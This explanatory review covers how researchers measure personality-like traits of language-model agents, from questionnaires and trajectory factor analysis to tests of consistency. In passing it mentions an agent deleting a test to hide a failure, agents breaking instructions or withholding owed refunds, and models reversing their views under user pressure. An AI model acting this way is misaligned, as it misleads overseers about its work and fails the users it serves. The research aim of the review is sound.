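# Personality and risk profiles of language models as shown by their behaviour in agentic tasks

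## Traits, situations and the kinds of evidence for them

Language models from different developers often do the same job in different ways. When a missing compiler stopped a software build, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran long batches of commands, while Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-4.5 narrated each check it made (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*). Users tend to describe such differences in personality terms, calling one model cautious and another pushy. Research has to settle separately whether models differ on a given task, whether the difference holds on other tasks, and whether a human trait word describes it correctly. A model could place bigger bets than its rivals at poker but smaller ones in an investment game, in which case calling it "bold" would fit the poker results and mislead about the investment game.

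### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers usually count each trained version, such as GPT-5.1, as a separate model. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, for example by sending emails, running code or placing orders. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The same model can behave differently in a different harness, so a fair comparison of models either keeps the harness fixed or corrects for it statistically. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did at each step of one agent run.

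A *trait* is a tendency that recurs across occasions and tasks and distinguishes one model from another. A model's *profile* is its standing on several traits relative to other models, so it can change with the comparison group even if the model stays the same. A *persona* is the character that a model presents or that observers take it to have, perhaps because a prompt tells it to play a shy person. A model can show a vivid persona in one conversation without having a corresponding trait.

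### Does conduct follow character or situation?

Psychologists argued for more than two decades over whether people have traits in this sense. In 1968 Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, which held that behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to describe it. His best-known evidence was the correlation between trait scores from questionnaires and behaviour measured in other ways, which was usually between 0.20 and 0.30. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how well one quantity predicts another, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Mischel called this correlation the "personality coefficient", in a passage reproduced in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009). A later critic raised the upper limit to 0.40.

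Comparing people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another gave no better results. Theodore Newcomb had kept daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time someone talked at table or played alone, and found an average correlation across situations of about 0.14. According to Mischel's later review, *Integrative Science of the Person*, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to move into social psychology.

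Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should not compare single acts. Any one act depends on passing circumstances, whose effects tend to cancel out over many occasions. W. W. Norton's *Quality of Data*, a chapter from Funder's textbook, illustrates the principle with a school exercise in which pupils measured a distance of about a kilometre by repeatedly laying down a metre-long stick. Individual measurements ranged from about 750 to over 1,200 metres, but the averages of three classes were 957, 959 and 956.

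The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, puts a figure on the gain. If r is the correlation between two single acts, then the correlation between two averages, each over k comparable acts, is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this gives 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. The result follows if each act is the sum of a steady part that belongs to the person and a random part that belongs to the occasion. A correlation of 0.2 means that the steady part makes up one fifth of the variance, so the ratio of steady to random variance is 1 to 4. Averaging 20 acts leaves the steady variance at 1 and divides the random variance by 20, from 4 to 0.2. The steady share is then 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would rise to about 0.77 if one could average over 20 comparable situations.

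Under the formula, an average over 20 acts correlates with one further act at only about 0.41, so the next act stays hard to predict. If r is zero, averaging does not help. Twenty runs of one task give a reliable estimate for that task but do not show what the model does on others. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions* draws a related distinction between the dispute, which was about whether stable traits exist, and Epstein's solution, which was a method for measuring them.

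Defenders of traits also argued that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. *The Person-Situation Debate*, another of Funder's chapters, published by W. W. Norton, explains that it allows correct predictions about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also reports that Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated the effects in three classic experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, and found them to be about 0.40 or less. A wider review put the typical effect of a situation at 0.21. Correlations this weak therefore cannot rule out the influence of traits without also ruling out that of situations.

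The claim that survived the debate is that people tend to keep the same order on a trait when the situation changes. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. The equivalent for models is *cross-task consistency*, the degree to which they keep the same order on a trait when the task changes. Models can be consistent in this sense even if they all become more careful when the stakes rise, provided that the most careful model at low stakes is still the most careful at high stakes.

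### Four kinds of evidence

Personality psychologists sort their evidence into self-reports, observer ratings, behavioural records and life outcomes. Funder's chapter *Personality Data*, published by W. W. Norton, compares the four and treats each as a clue that can mislead. All four have counterparts for language models, but the counterparts do not have exactly the same strengths and weaknesses.

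A *self-report* is a model's description of itself, usually given in a questionnaire. Self-reports are easy to collect, and people can base theirs on having been present in every situation of their lives and on some access to their own intentions. A model has no record of earlier runs unless the harness stores them, so its answer to a question about risk-taking cannot be based on observations of its own past risk-taking. The answer shows how the model describes itself under a particular wording, and has to be checked against its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found at most weak correlations between models' self-reports and their behaviour.

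But a weak correlation does not by itself prove the questionnaire wrong, because a noisy behavioural test can hide a real relation. In people, self-report measures of self-control correlate at only about 0.10 on average with tasks meant to measure executive functioning (the mental control of attention and action). *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* relates this to the known problem that many of these tasks give unreliable scores.

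An *observer rating* is a trait score that a person or another model gives after reading a model's output. People who rate an acquaintance can draw on hundreds of episodes, and psychologists average several acquaintances' ratings to reduce error. A judge who reads one chat transcript has far less evidence and can rate only what that chat brought out. This is no drawback for qualities such as charm, because a model is charming if readers find it so. Observer ratings are therefore direct evidence about a model's persona but indirect evidence about its traits.

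*Behavioural records* document what the agent did. They are the scarcest kind of evidence in human research, because following people around is difficult and expensive. Agents routinely leave complete trajectories, which is the main reason studies of personality in models can rely on conduct to an extent that studies of people seldom could. These records can still be hard to interpret. An agent that reads a file twice before deleting it may be careful, or it may be following an instruction in its harness to read every file twice.

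*Life outcomes* are evidence of how a person is faring in the world. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the result it accumulates, such as the closing balance of a simulated shop or the share of tasks it completed. These figures are objective and often what the operator cares about, but they have many causes. An agent may go bankrupt because it was reckless, unlucky or bad at arithmetic, and the balance does not show which.

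### Three tests of a trait

Whatever the evidence, a behaviour counts as a trait of a model only if it repeats within a task, holds across tasks, and differs between models. Zhao and colleagues tested 318 candidate features from a collection of 345,667 trajectories, and only 79 met all three conditions.

Philosophers of moral character make a similar distinction. John Doris, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), uses "stability" for conduct that recurs when the same kind of situation recurs, and "consistency" for conduct that persists when the situation changes. A person whose temperance is only stable eats moderately at restaurants every week. If it is also consistent, they drink moderately and eat moderately at home too. Doris accepts that stability is widespread but doubts that consistency is.

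To test whether a difference between models repeats on the same task, a researcher randomly splits each model's runs into two halves and checks whether the halves agree. To test whether the difference holds across tasks, the researcher correlates the models' average scores on one task with their averages on another. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which an agent broke at least one of its instructions, with 50 runs in each half.

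| | Refund desk, first half | Refund desk, second half | Travel booking, first half | Travel booking, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 42% | 10% | 12% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% | 38% | 40% |

Each model's two halves agree within two percentage points, so the difference repeats. Anyone who had seen only the refund desk would call Model A the rule-breaker, with good statistics to support the claim. The order then reverses at the travel desk. Over both tasks Model A breaks instructions in 26 percent of runs and Model B in 25, and a thousand further runs of the same two tasks would do nothing to make rule-breaking a general trait of either. (A real study needs more models than this, since two models can only keep their order or swap it. Zhao and colleagues required at least four in common for each pair of tasks.)

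The pattern in the table is still a regularity. Mischel himself moved towards describing people by "if–then" patterns. At a summer camp for children, he and his colleagues recorded aggression separately for situations such as teasing by a peer or a warning from an adult, and treated each child's pattern across these situations as that child's signature. One could likewise describe Model A as an agent that breaks instructions if it handles refunds. Funder argues that such narrow descriptions explain little, because "breaks rules at the refund desk" only restates the observation, whereas a broad trait can be used to make predictions about new situations, which can turn out wrong. He adds that narrow patterns are harder to measure. In one study he cites, stability was around 0.80 for people's general tendencies but only about 0.30 for their situation-by-situation patterns.

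The test of separation measures the size of the differences between models with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among runs of the same model. If one model apologises in 5 percent of its runs and another in 3 percent, the gap would show up reliably on every task given enough runs, but whether a particular trajectory contains an apology would still reveal almost nothing about which model produced it. The intraclass correlation is also the r in the Spearman-Brown formula when the acts are single runs of the same model. Zhao and colleagues set their minimum at 0.10. At that value, averages of 20 comparable runs would correlate at about 0.69.

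Whether models behave differently from one another depends partly on the task. Psychologists call a situation strong when norms or conventions make nearly everyone act alike, and weak when they leave people free to differ. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to exam questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, which cannot distinguish between candidates. A harness with detailed instructions for every step is probably a strong situation for an agent. If all models follow the rules there, their behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with more freedom.

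Similarly, in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) told agents to be high or low on one trait and placed them in casual conversation, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a talk with someone in distress. The contrast between high and low was clear in casual conversation and weaker in the refund dispute. On the artworks task, the contrast was marked in a language model's ratings but reduced in the scores of a classifier that used only the wording. Because the personas came from prompts, the experiment is much better evidence of how a setting weakens or strengthens the expression of a personality than of what personality a model has by default.

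### The Big Five and narrower measures

The trait words in this research mostly come from the *Big Five*, the standard dimensions of human personality. They are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (planning and follow-through), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (cooperation and politeness) and neuroticism (proneness to fear and worry). One route to these dimensions began with dictionary words. Lewis Goldberg assembled long lists of trait adjectives, asked people to rate themselves or others on each, and applied factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. Ratings of "fearful" and "fretful", for instance, were correlated, and both words were grouped under neuroticism.

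These groupings describe which qualities go together in people. The same qualities may not go together in a language model, and the more pressing traits for agents cut across the five groupings. *Risk attitude* is how cautiously or boldly an agent acts at a given level of perceived risk. It is separate from rule-following, since an agent can take a large risk within the rules by putting half its budget into one permitted investment, or break a rule, possibly at no risk to itself, by withholding a refund it owes. Agreeableness can even work against rule-following, because an agent that goes along with whatever the user wants will break a rule when the user asks it to. Each tendency needs its own measure, because a single score for good conduct could rate a polite agent that cheats the same as a blunt but honest one.

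### Disposition and competence

A disposition is what an agent tends to do when it could have done otherwise, while competence is what it is able to do. The same act can reflect a disposition or a lack of competence. For example, an agent that overspends may have an appetite for risk, or it may have lost track of its balance. Mischel's later theory distinguished the two in people, listing competencies separately from goals and values.

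None of the three tests can distinguish recklessness from a lack of ability. A model that cannot add up a column of figures will fail at it repeatedly, on every task that involves money, while other models succeed. Its overspending would therefore pass all three tests for a trait, but it would still be wrong to call the model "reckless".

Researchers need other checks, such as ordering the agent to take the cautious course and seeing whether it can. For risk attitude, they can also ask the agent to estimate the danger before it acts. An agent that puts a 30 percent chance of ruin at 1 percent has misjudged the risk, and may be quite cautious given what it believes. The trajectory sometimes helps too. If the agent restates a rule shortly before breaking it, it probably knew the rule, but it may not have seen how the rule applied.

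Even when a trait is measured well, its effect on performance can be unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that models which state their next step more often also succeed at more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, and concluded that planning directly aids success. It may, but the correlation would be the same if more capable models happened to write out more plans.

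## Finding traits in the records of agents at work

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced A-B-D (for Agent Behavioral-Data), a method for finding traits in records of tasks that agents have already attempted. They counted what the agents did and how they wrote, and only then looked for traits in the counts. Experimenters usually start with a trait and build a situation to test for it, such as one that calls for caution when they want to know whether a model is cautious.

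### From public runs to a balanced sample

Zhao and colleagues started with 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They discarded 63,485 runs by models outside their target group, mostly variants fine-tuned for particular purposes, along with 43,001 runs of fewer than five events or steps and 18,294 records that held a result but no trajectory. They also removed 49 models that appeared in fewer than two task categories, because they could not tell whether those models' habits carried over from one category to another. They then drew at most 30 runs from each remaining combination of model, task category and harness, balancing successes and failures where they knew the outcome. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses in 12 task categories, such as software engineering, dialogue, web use and office work.

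The cap limits the weight of any one combination but not of any one benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplies 14,296 of the trajectories, just over half. Its tasks fall into six of the 12 categories, but agents do all of them through a computer's command line, so agreement between two of those categories is weaker evidence of a general trait than agreement between, say, command-line work and dialogue with a customer.

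### Turning a run into numbers

To count actions, Zhao and colleagues used a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built it in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It divides behaviour into ten broad actions: grounding (exchanges with users, tools and surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These are subdivided into 46 sub-actions and then 120 finer categories. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that research papers may describe what designers want an agent to do and leave out small habits that can be seen only in the traces.

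A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did the labelling. It read 947,383 steps one at a time, with the eight preceding steps as context. From each step it picked up to three short quotes and assigned each to an action and a sub-action. The result was almost 1.9 million labelled quotes, which Zhao and colleagues condensed into 211 features per trajectory:

- 12 features measure frequency, such as the share of quotes labelled as planning.
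- 46 measure which actions occur together in one step.
- 103 measure sequence, such as the probability that a step with planning follows a step with evaluating.
- 50 measure timing, such as how common reasoning is in the first third of the run.

Another 107 features describe language. They come from LIWC-22, a program that uses a dictionary to assign words to categories, such as pronouns, negations and words of positive emotion, and reports the percentage of words in each. The researchers first removed code, file paths and terminal output so that the program would analyse only prose.

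### Separating the model from its task and harness

Raw counts would mostly reflect an agent's task and the software around it, called a harness or scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises earlier trajectory studies on this ground. One of them compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness with DeepSeek-V3 in the Prometheus harness, so nobody could tell whether the model or the harness had caused the differences. The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' comparison of two software-repair systems. Executing made up 29.5 percent of the labels for SWE-agent and 17.3 percent for HyperAgent, but the two systems organise the work differently, so the gap is not evidence of a model's traits.

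A-B-D addresses this with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that combines fixed effects for conditions with random effects for individuals. For each feature, it breaks the value y in a trajectory into five parts:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

Here μ is a baseline, α and β are the average effects of the task category and the harness, γ is the model's own tendency and e is whatever is left over. The analysis estimates all the parts together and then subtracts the task and harness effects. Suppose that planning makes up 30 percent of a model's labels in a harness that tells every agent to keep a to-do list, and that this harness adds an estimated 10 points. The adjusted value is then 20 percent, apart from a constant that restores the overall average. Although γ is not subtracted, the regression needs it. If Claude models had produced most of the runs in one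 harness, a regression without γ would attribute Claude's habits to that harness and subtract them. Zhao and colleagues left out harnesses that hosted only one model, because the effects of the model and the harness cannot be separated there.

Subtraction assumes that a harness shifts all models by the same amount. A strict harness may instead shrink the differences between models, and subtracting a constant cannot restore them. According to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), an agent's next action was predictable 82 percent of the time in Agentless, a harness with a fixed procedure, but only 50 percent of the time for Claude-3.5 with an open-ended harness. The formula also has no term for a model that behaves unusually in one harness or task, so that behaviour ends up in the leftover part or distorts the model's average.

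Large differences between models still remain when the harness is the same. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared how models edit files under one harness. GPT-5.5 made 69.0 percent of its edits with Python scripts and 0.5 percent with the harness's editing command. Claude Opus 4.7 made 4.6 percent with Python scripts and 37.0 percent with the editing command.

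### What the filters let through

The adjusted features then had to pass the three tests of a trait. For the first, repetition within a task, Zhao and colleagues required a split-half reliability of at least 0.7. This figure includes the Spearman-Brown correction, so the two halves needed to correlate at only about 0.54. Of the 318 features, 179 passed. The second test required an average correlation of at least 0.3 between tasks, which left 118. The third required an intraclass correlation of at least 0.10, which left 79, of which 31 described actions and 48 described language.

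The threshold of 0.3 is the top of the range that Mischel reported for people. But many of the human figures come from single acts or brief observations, while each value here is an average of up to 30 runs in each of several harnesses. Averaging raises correlations, so the threshold is less strict for models than it appears. Most of the surviving features are well above it. The average correlation between tasks is 0.52 for the share of planning and 0.71 for the use of "we".

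The third threshold is low in absolute terms. At an intraclass correlation of 0.10, nine tenths of the variation left after removing the effects of task and harness is among runs of the same model. Of the 31 action features, 18 score below 0.20 and none scores above 0.36. A user therefore learns rather little about a model from watching one run. For example, one model might be a standard deviation above the average model on some feature and another a standard deviation below. If the values follow bell curves, a run from the higher model will show more of the behaviour than a run from the lower one about 68 percent of the time at an intraclass correlation of 0.10. For the share of planning, where the correlation is 0.24, it will do so about 79 percent of the time.

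Other researchers can nevertheless identify models from their behaviour with high accuracy. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* distinguished 111 combinations of model and harness. A profile of eight features identified the right combination in unfamiliar repositories at least 85 percent of the time, against about 1 percent for guessing. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses 272 measurements from six test runs to check which model a coding service is running. Each feature may still be weak evidence by itself, because many weak clues can together identify a model reliably. The clues also need not be traits, since a preference for Python scripts can identify GPT-5.5 but doesn't show how it would treat a customer.

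### From 79 features to six factors

Many of the surviving features rise and fall together. Models that plan a lot early in a run also tend to plan a lot late in it, and models that often write "we" also tend to write "you" often. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. Each feature has a loading on each factor. Because the factors here are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the feature and the factor. Multiplying two features' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between the two features. For example, the share of planning loads 0.78 and 0.53 on the two action factors, and the step from evaluating to planning loads 0.90 and 0.35, so the implied correlation is 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.53 × 0.35, or about 0.89.

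To decide how many factors to keep, Zhao and colleagues generated 500 random datasets the same size as their own and kept only factors stronger than 95 percent of those that arose by chance. They then rotated the factors so that each feature would load mainly on one of them, to make the factors easier to interpret. The action features yielded two factors and the language features four. The researchers named the factors only after these steps, and the names are interpretations.

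Each model has a score on each factor, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The table gives the two highest and two lowest scores among the 78 published entries. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Meta makes the Llama models.

| Factor | Behaviour that raises the score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next move at almost every step | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 (1.98), Kimi-K3 (1.72) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65), o4-Mini (−1.75) |
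| Deliberate | Analysing the latest observation before acting | Kimi-K2.7-Code (3.22), Llama-3.1-70B (3.13) | Gemini-2.5-Flash (−1.53), GPT-5-Nano (−1.51) |
| Talkative | Writing full sentences instead of terse technical notes | GPT-4o (3.17), Llama-3.1-405B (2.87) | GPT-5-Codex (−1.86), GPT-5.1-Codex (−1.50) |
| Responsible | Writing "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, June 2024 (4.33), GPT-4o (3.23) | Qwen3.6-27B (−1.54), Qwen3.7-Plus (−1.48) |
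| Energetic | Narrating one's own checks, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (1.92), MiniMax-M2.1 (1.66) | GPT-5.6 (−2.22), Kimi-K3 (−1.97) |
| Absolutist | Writing "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini-3-Pro (4.18), DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.49) | GPT-5.6 (−1.85), MiniMax-M2.1 (−1.50) |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate these scores with the missing compiler that GPT-5.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 handled so differently. They compare three models, run in the same harness, at the point where a build of the SQLite database failed in one Terminal-Bench task. GPT-5.1's long batches of commands fit its planful score, the lowest in the sample, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5's running commentary fits its score of 1.18 on energetic. The example makes the factors easy to picture, but it is a single task chosen for illustration, so it adds no evidence that the differences are general.

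Some of the trait names suggest more than the word counts measure. "Responsible" measures how an agent addresses the reader, not how dutiful it is. An agent would raise its score by writing "Thanks! We will now delete your backups" and lower it by writing "I made a backup first", because "I" counts against it. Claude-Sonnet-4.6, the most planful model, has one of the lowest responsible scores, which does not mean that it is careless. "Talkative" concerns the form of sentences, so a model could score high with short messages. "Absolutist" can also mislead, because negations count towards it, even when an agent correctly reports that a file does not exist.

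The labels "planful" and "deliberate" fit the measurements better, but these traits are partly a product of the method. Of the 31 action features, 20 involve planning or reasoning. A model that plans often will have high values for planning early, in the middle and late, and its planning steps will also be likely to follow almost any other kind of step. These features would therefore correlate even if models differed only in how often they plan. The two action factors together explain 78 percent of the variance between model averages on the features that passed the filters, not 78 percent of everything agents do.

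The data may also miss some plans. The researchers analysed the reasoning in the trajectories, but OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of models such as o3 and GPT-5.1, so they could not label plans that appeared only there. This could contribute to the low planful scores of most OpenAI models, but it cannot be the only cause, because GPT-4.1, which does no hidden reasoning, also scores low (−1.10).

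### Newer models and more successful models

Release date correlates with five of the six factors. Newer models tend to score higher on planful (0.42) and lower on deliberate (−0.24), talkative (−0.36), energetic (−0.53) and responsible (−0.68). Scores can change abruptly within one model family. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 score −2.65 and −1.62 on planful, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 score 0.71 and 0.86. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 is among the more energetic models, while Claude-Opus-4.8, at −1.46, is among the least energetic. A family's reputation from one release may therefore be wrong for the next. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for agentic work has rewarded terse execution over conversation. That is plausible, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without such training.

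Task success correlates positively with planful, at 0.38, and negatively with responsible, at −0.31. The negative correlation may arise only because older models both use "we" more and solve fewer tasks. If two quantities are related only through a third, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the third. A correlation of about 0.46 between release date and success would be enough to explain all of the −0.31. Explaining the planful link in the same way would require a correlation of about 0.90 between release date and success, which is much less likely, so release date alone probably does not account for that link, though general ability might.

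The success figures are rough because they are raw averages, which don't account for some models attempting harder tasks than others. The sampling also balanced successful and failed runs within each group. If the averages come from this sample, that balancing pulls strong and weak models towards the same success rate.

### Checks on the labels and the factors

The interpretation of the two action factors depends on how accurate the labels are. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight trajectories. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 over all ten actions, but only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the two labels on which the action factors mainly depend. The model labelled planning in 22 steps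 and the person in 11. For memory operations, the counts were 0 and 13.

Random mistakes would do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over thousands of steps, but a systematic error is more serious. If GPT-OSS-120B recognises a plan more readily in chatty prose than in clipped notes, for example, a difference in wording will look like a difference in planning. This false difference will also pass all three filters, since the same error recurs in both halves of the data and on every task. The 56 steps are too few to tell whether random or systematic errors prevail. The language features avoid this problem because they are counted using a dictionary.

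Gao and colleagues report far better agreement between labellers using the same taxonomy. Two people who labelled 90 quotes from trajectories reached a kappa of 0.81 for the ten actions, but only 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the finest categories. Three language models, each compared with a person on 36 quotes, reached kappas of 0.66 to 0.79 for the actions. Much of the gap is probably due to procedure, because these labellers judged the same quotes, whereas in the A-B-D check the person and the model each chose which parts of a step to quote. An automated analysis has to both select sentences and label them. People seem to agree fairly well on whether a given sentence is a plan, but less well on which sentences in a long step deserve a label.

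To test whether the factors depend on any one kind of task, Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 task categories in turn, reran the whole procedure and compared the new loadings with the originals. They measured similarity with a coefficient that equals 1 for identical patterns. The two action factors reappeared every time, with coefficients of at least 0.97. The language factors were less stable, and only six of the 12 reruns produced exactly four of them. Absolutist was the weakest, as its coefficient fell to 0.61 when software engineering was removed and the factor disappeared when dialogue was removed.

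This check shows that the same features keep grouping together, but not that the same models keep scoring high, as cross-task consistency requires. Zhao and colleagues tested cross-task consistency for individual features but did not report how well a model's factor score from eleven categories predicts its score on the twelfth.

The published scores list Claude-Opus-4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without. If both entries refer to the same model, as the names suggest, their scores should match. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is small enough to tell apart models at opposite ends of a scale but too large to rank models with similar scores. On the absolutist factor, one entry scores 2.38 and the other −0.66, a gap of about three standard deviations. If these are the same model, the absolutist ranking depends heavily on which runs were sampled.

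This procedure was very unlikely to reveal traits that matter for safety. The runs are benchmark tasks, mostly with nothing of value at stake, so agents had few occasions to gamble, deceive or hold back. The labels would also have missed any misbehaviour that did occur. "Executing" covers both running a test and deleting one to hide a failure, and none of the ten action labels distinguishes permitted from forbidden behaviour.

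### Axes chosen in advance

The alternative is to decide beforehand which traits matter and create situations that bring them out. Jeong (2026) did this in *MTI* with ten small open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 190 runs for each. The Model Temperament Index has four axes: reactivity (how much a model's answers change when only the wording or setting of a task changes), compliance (whether it gives way when instructions or pressure conflict with its default), sociality (how much it attends to the relationship without being told to) and resilience (how well its performance holds up under stress).

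The compliance test first asked the model's opinion on a debatable matter, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work. The user then disagreed in five increasingly forceful turns, from polite dissent to saying that the model did not understand the topic. The score was the share of scenarios in which the model reversed its position. Gemma2 did so in all of them and Qwen3 in none. Part of the resilience test used questions that contained a falsehood, such as that Seoul is no longer the capital of South Korea. Qwen3 was the most easily misled of the instruction-trained models on these questions, with a score of 0.81, while Gemma2 did better at 0.93. Across the nine instruction-trained models, the correlation between yielding on opinions and resisting false premises is about 0.07, so a single trait of "giving in" would not describe these results.

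Ordinary coding runs would seldom reveal such a contrast, because nobody argues with the agent about its opinions. A designed test can also check ability first. Jeong checked whether a model could follow a formatting rule before attributing its failure to do so to disposition. A-B-D has no way to make this check. However, a researcher using a designed test can find only the traits that its axes cover.

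The evidence for these particular axes is thin. Jeong describes them as largely independent because no correlation between them exceeded 0.42 in size. With nine models, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The largest, −0.41 between reactivity and resilience, is compatible with anything from a very strong negative relation to a moderate positive one. Many of the scores came from simple word counts, which for sociality covered words such as "team", "stress" and "support". Jeong also turned the scores into four-letter types using cut-offs taken from the same ten models, and some of the types do not follow the cut-offs. Mistral's sociality score of 0.18 is in the mixed range, but its type lists it as solitary.

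The tests consist mainly of conversation, so their relevance to agents is also uncertain. For four of the models, Jeong had records of a game in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Sociality towards a user and cooperation in the game correlated at −0.12. Four models are too few to settle the question, but this result does not support treating the two as one trait.

### How closely an agent repeats itself

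Some of the variation within a model occurs even when the task stays the same. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search, open a document or answer, and each model attempted each question ten times. Across ten attempts at the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

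This variability behaves somewhat like a trait. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software repairs, five times each, and measured how much the number of steps varied between attempts. The standard deviation was 17.7 percent of the mean for Claude, 30.3 percent for GPT-5, 46.8 percent for Gemini and 68.9 percent for Llama. This is the same order as before, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The order for run length was also the same on both benchmarks, with GPT-5 taking the fewest steps, followed by Llama, Claude and Gemini. The models differed much more in run length when they had more freedom, taking between 4.2 and 5.4 steps on the brief, constrained questions and between 10.5 and 81.8 on the repairs.

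How consistent an agent appears depends on the level of detail at which its runs are compared. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models carry out 19 office-style tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. One measure compared the order in which tools were used in each pair of runs. It divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run searches, opens and sends while another only searches and sends, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87 on this measure, but only 0.69 on a second measure that compared what the agents typed into the tools, such as search terms and dates.

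Models differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Most of the difference came from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.71 while the other five ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. An older Llama model was also the least repeatable of the four in Mehta's study, which used different tasks. Yagubyan found that the wording of the task had a larger effect than the difference between models. The similarity of the inputs was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks.

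Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. Mehta's main experiment used 0.7. At zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest continuation, Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence in all five attempts, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences and Llama 2.3. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points to another source of variation in longer tasks, where a small difference in what a tool returns can send two runs down different paths even if the model makes no random choices.

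Repeatability also differs from reliability in the everyday sense, because a model can be consistently wrong. Mehta's agents answered 82 to 87 percent of questions correctly when their ten attempts followed at most two different sequences, and 41 to 65 percent when they followed four or more. This is partly because easy questions produce both correct answers and similar runs. But 61 percent of Claude's errors, compared with 25 percent of Llama's, came on questions where the model had done nearly the same thing every time.

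## What models say about themselves compared with what they do

Most research on the personality of language models has relied on questionnaires written for people, which are easy to give to any new model. It is less clear whether the answers predict anything about how the model will behave as an agent.

### How a model takes a personality test

The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements about things like being talkative or doing a thorough job. The respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each trait's score is the average rating of its eight to ten statements. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave the inventory to three OpenAI models. They presented the statements one after another, repeated any that did not get a valid number in reply, and ran the whole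 test 20 times per model. The table compares the models' average scores with those of a large human sample.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
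| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 rates itself about one and a half standard deviations more conscientious than the average person and about one standard deviation less neurotic. The same flattering profile appears with other models and in other languages. For Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), researchers questioned seven models ten times each in German and compared them with 70 people. The models rated themselves higher than the people did on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

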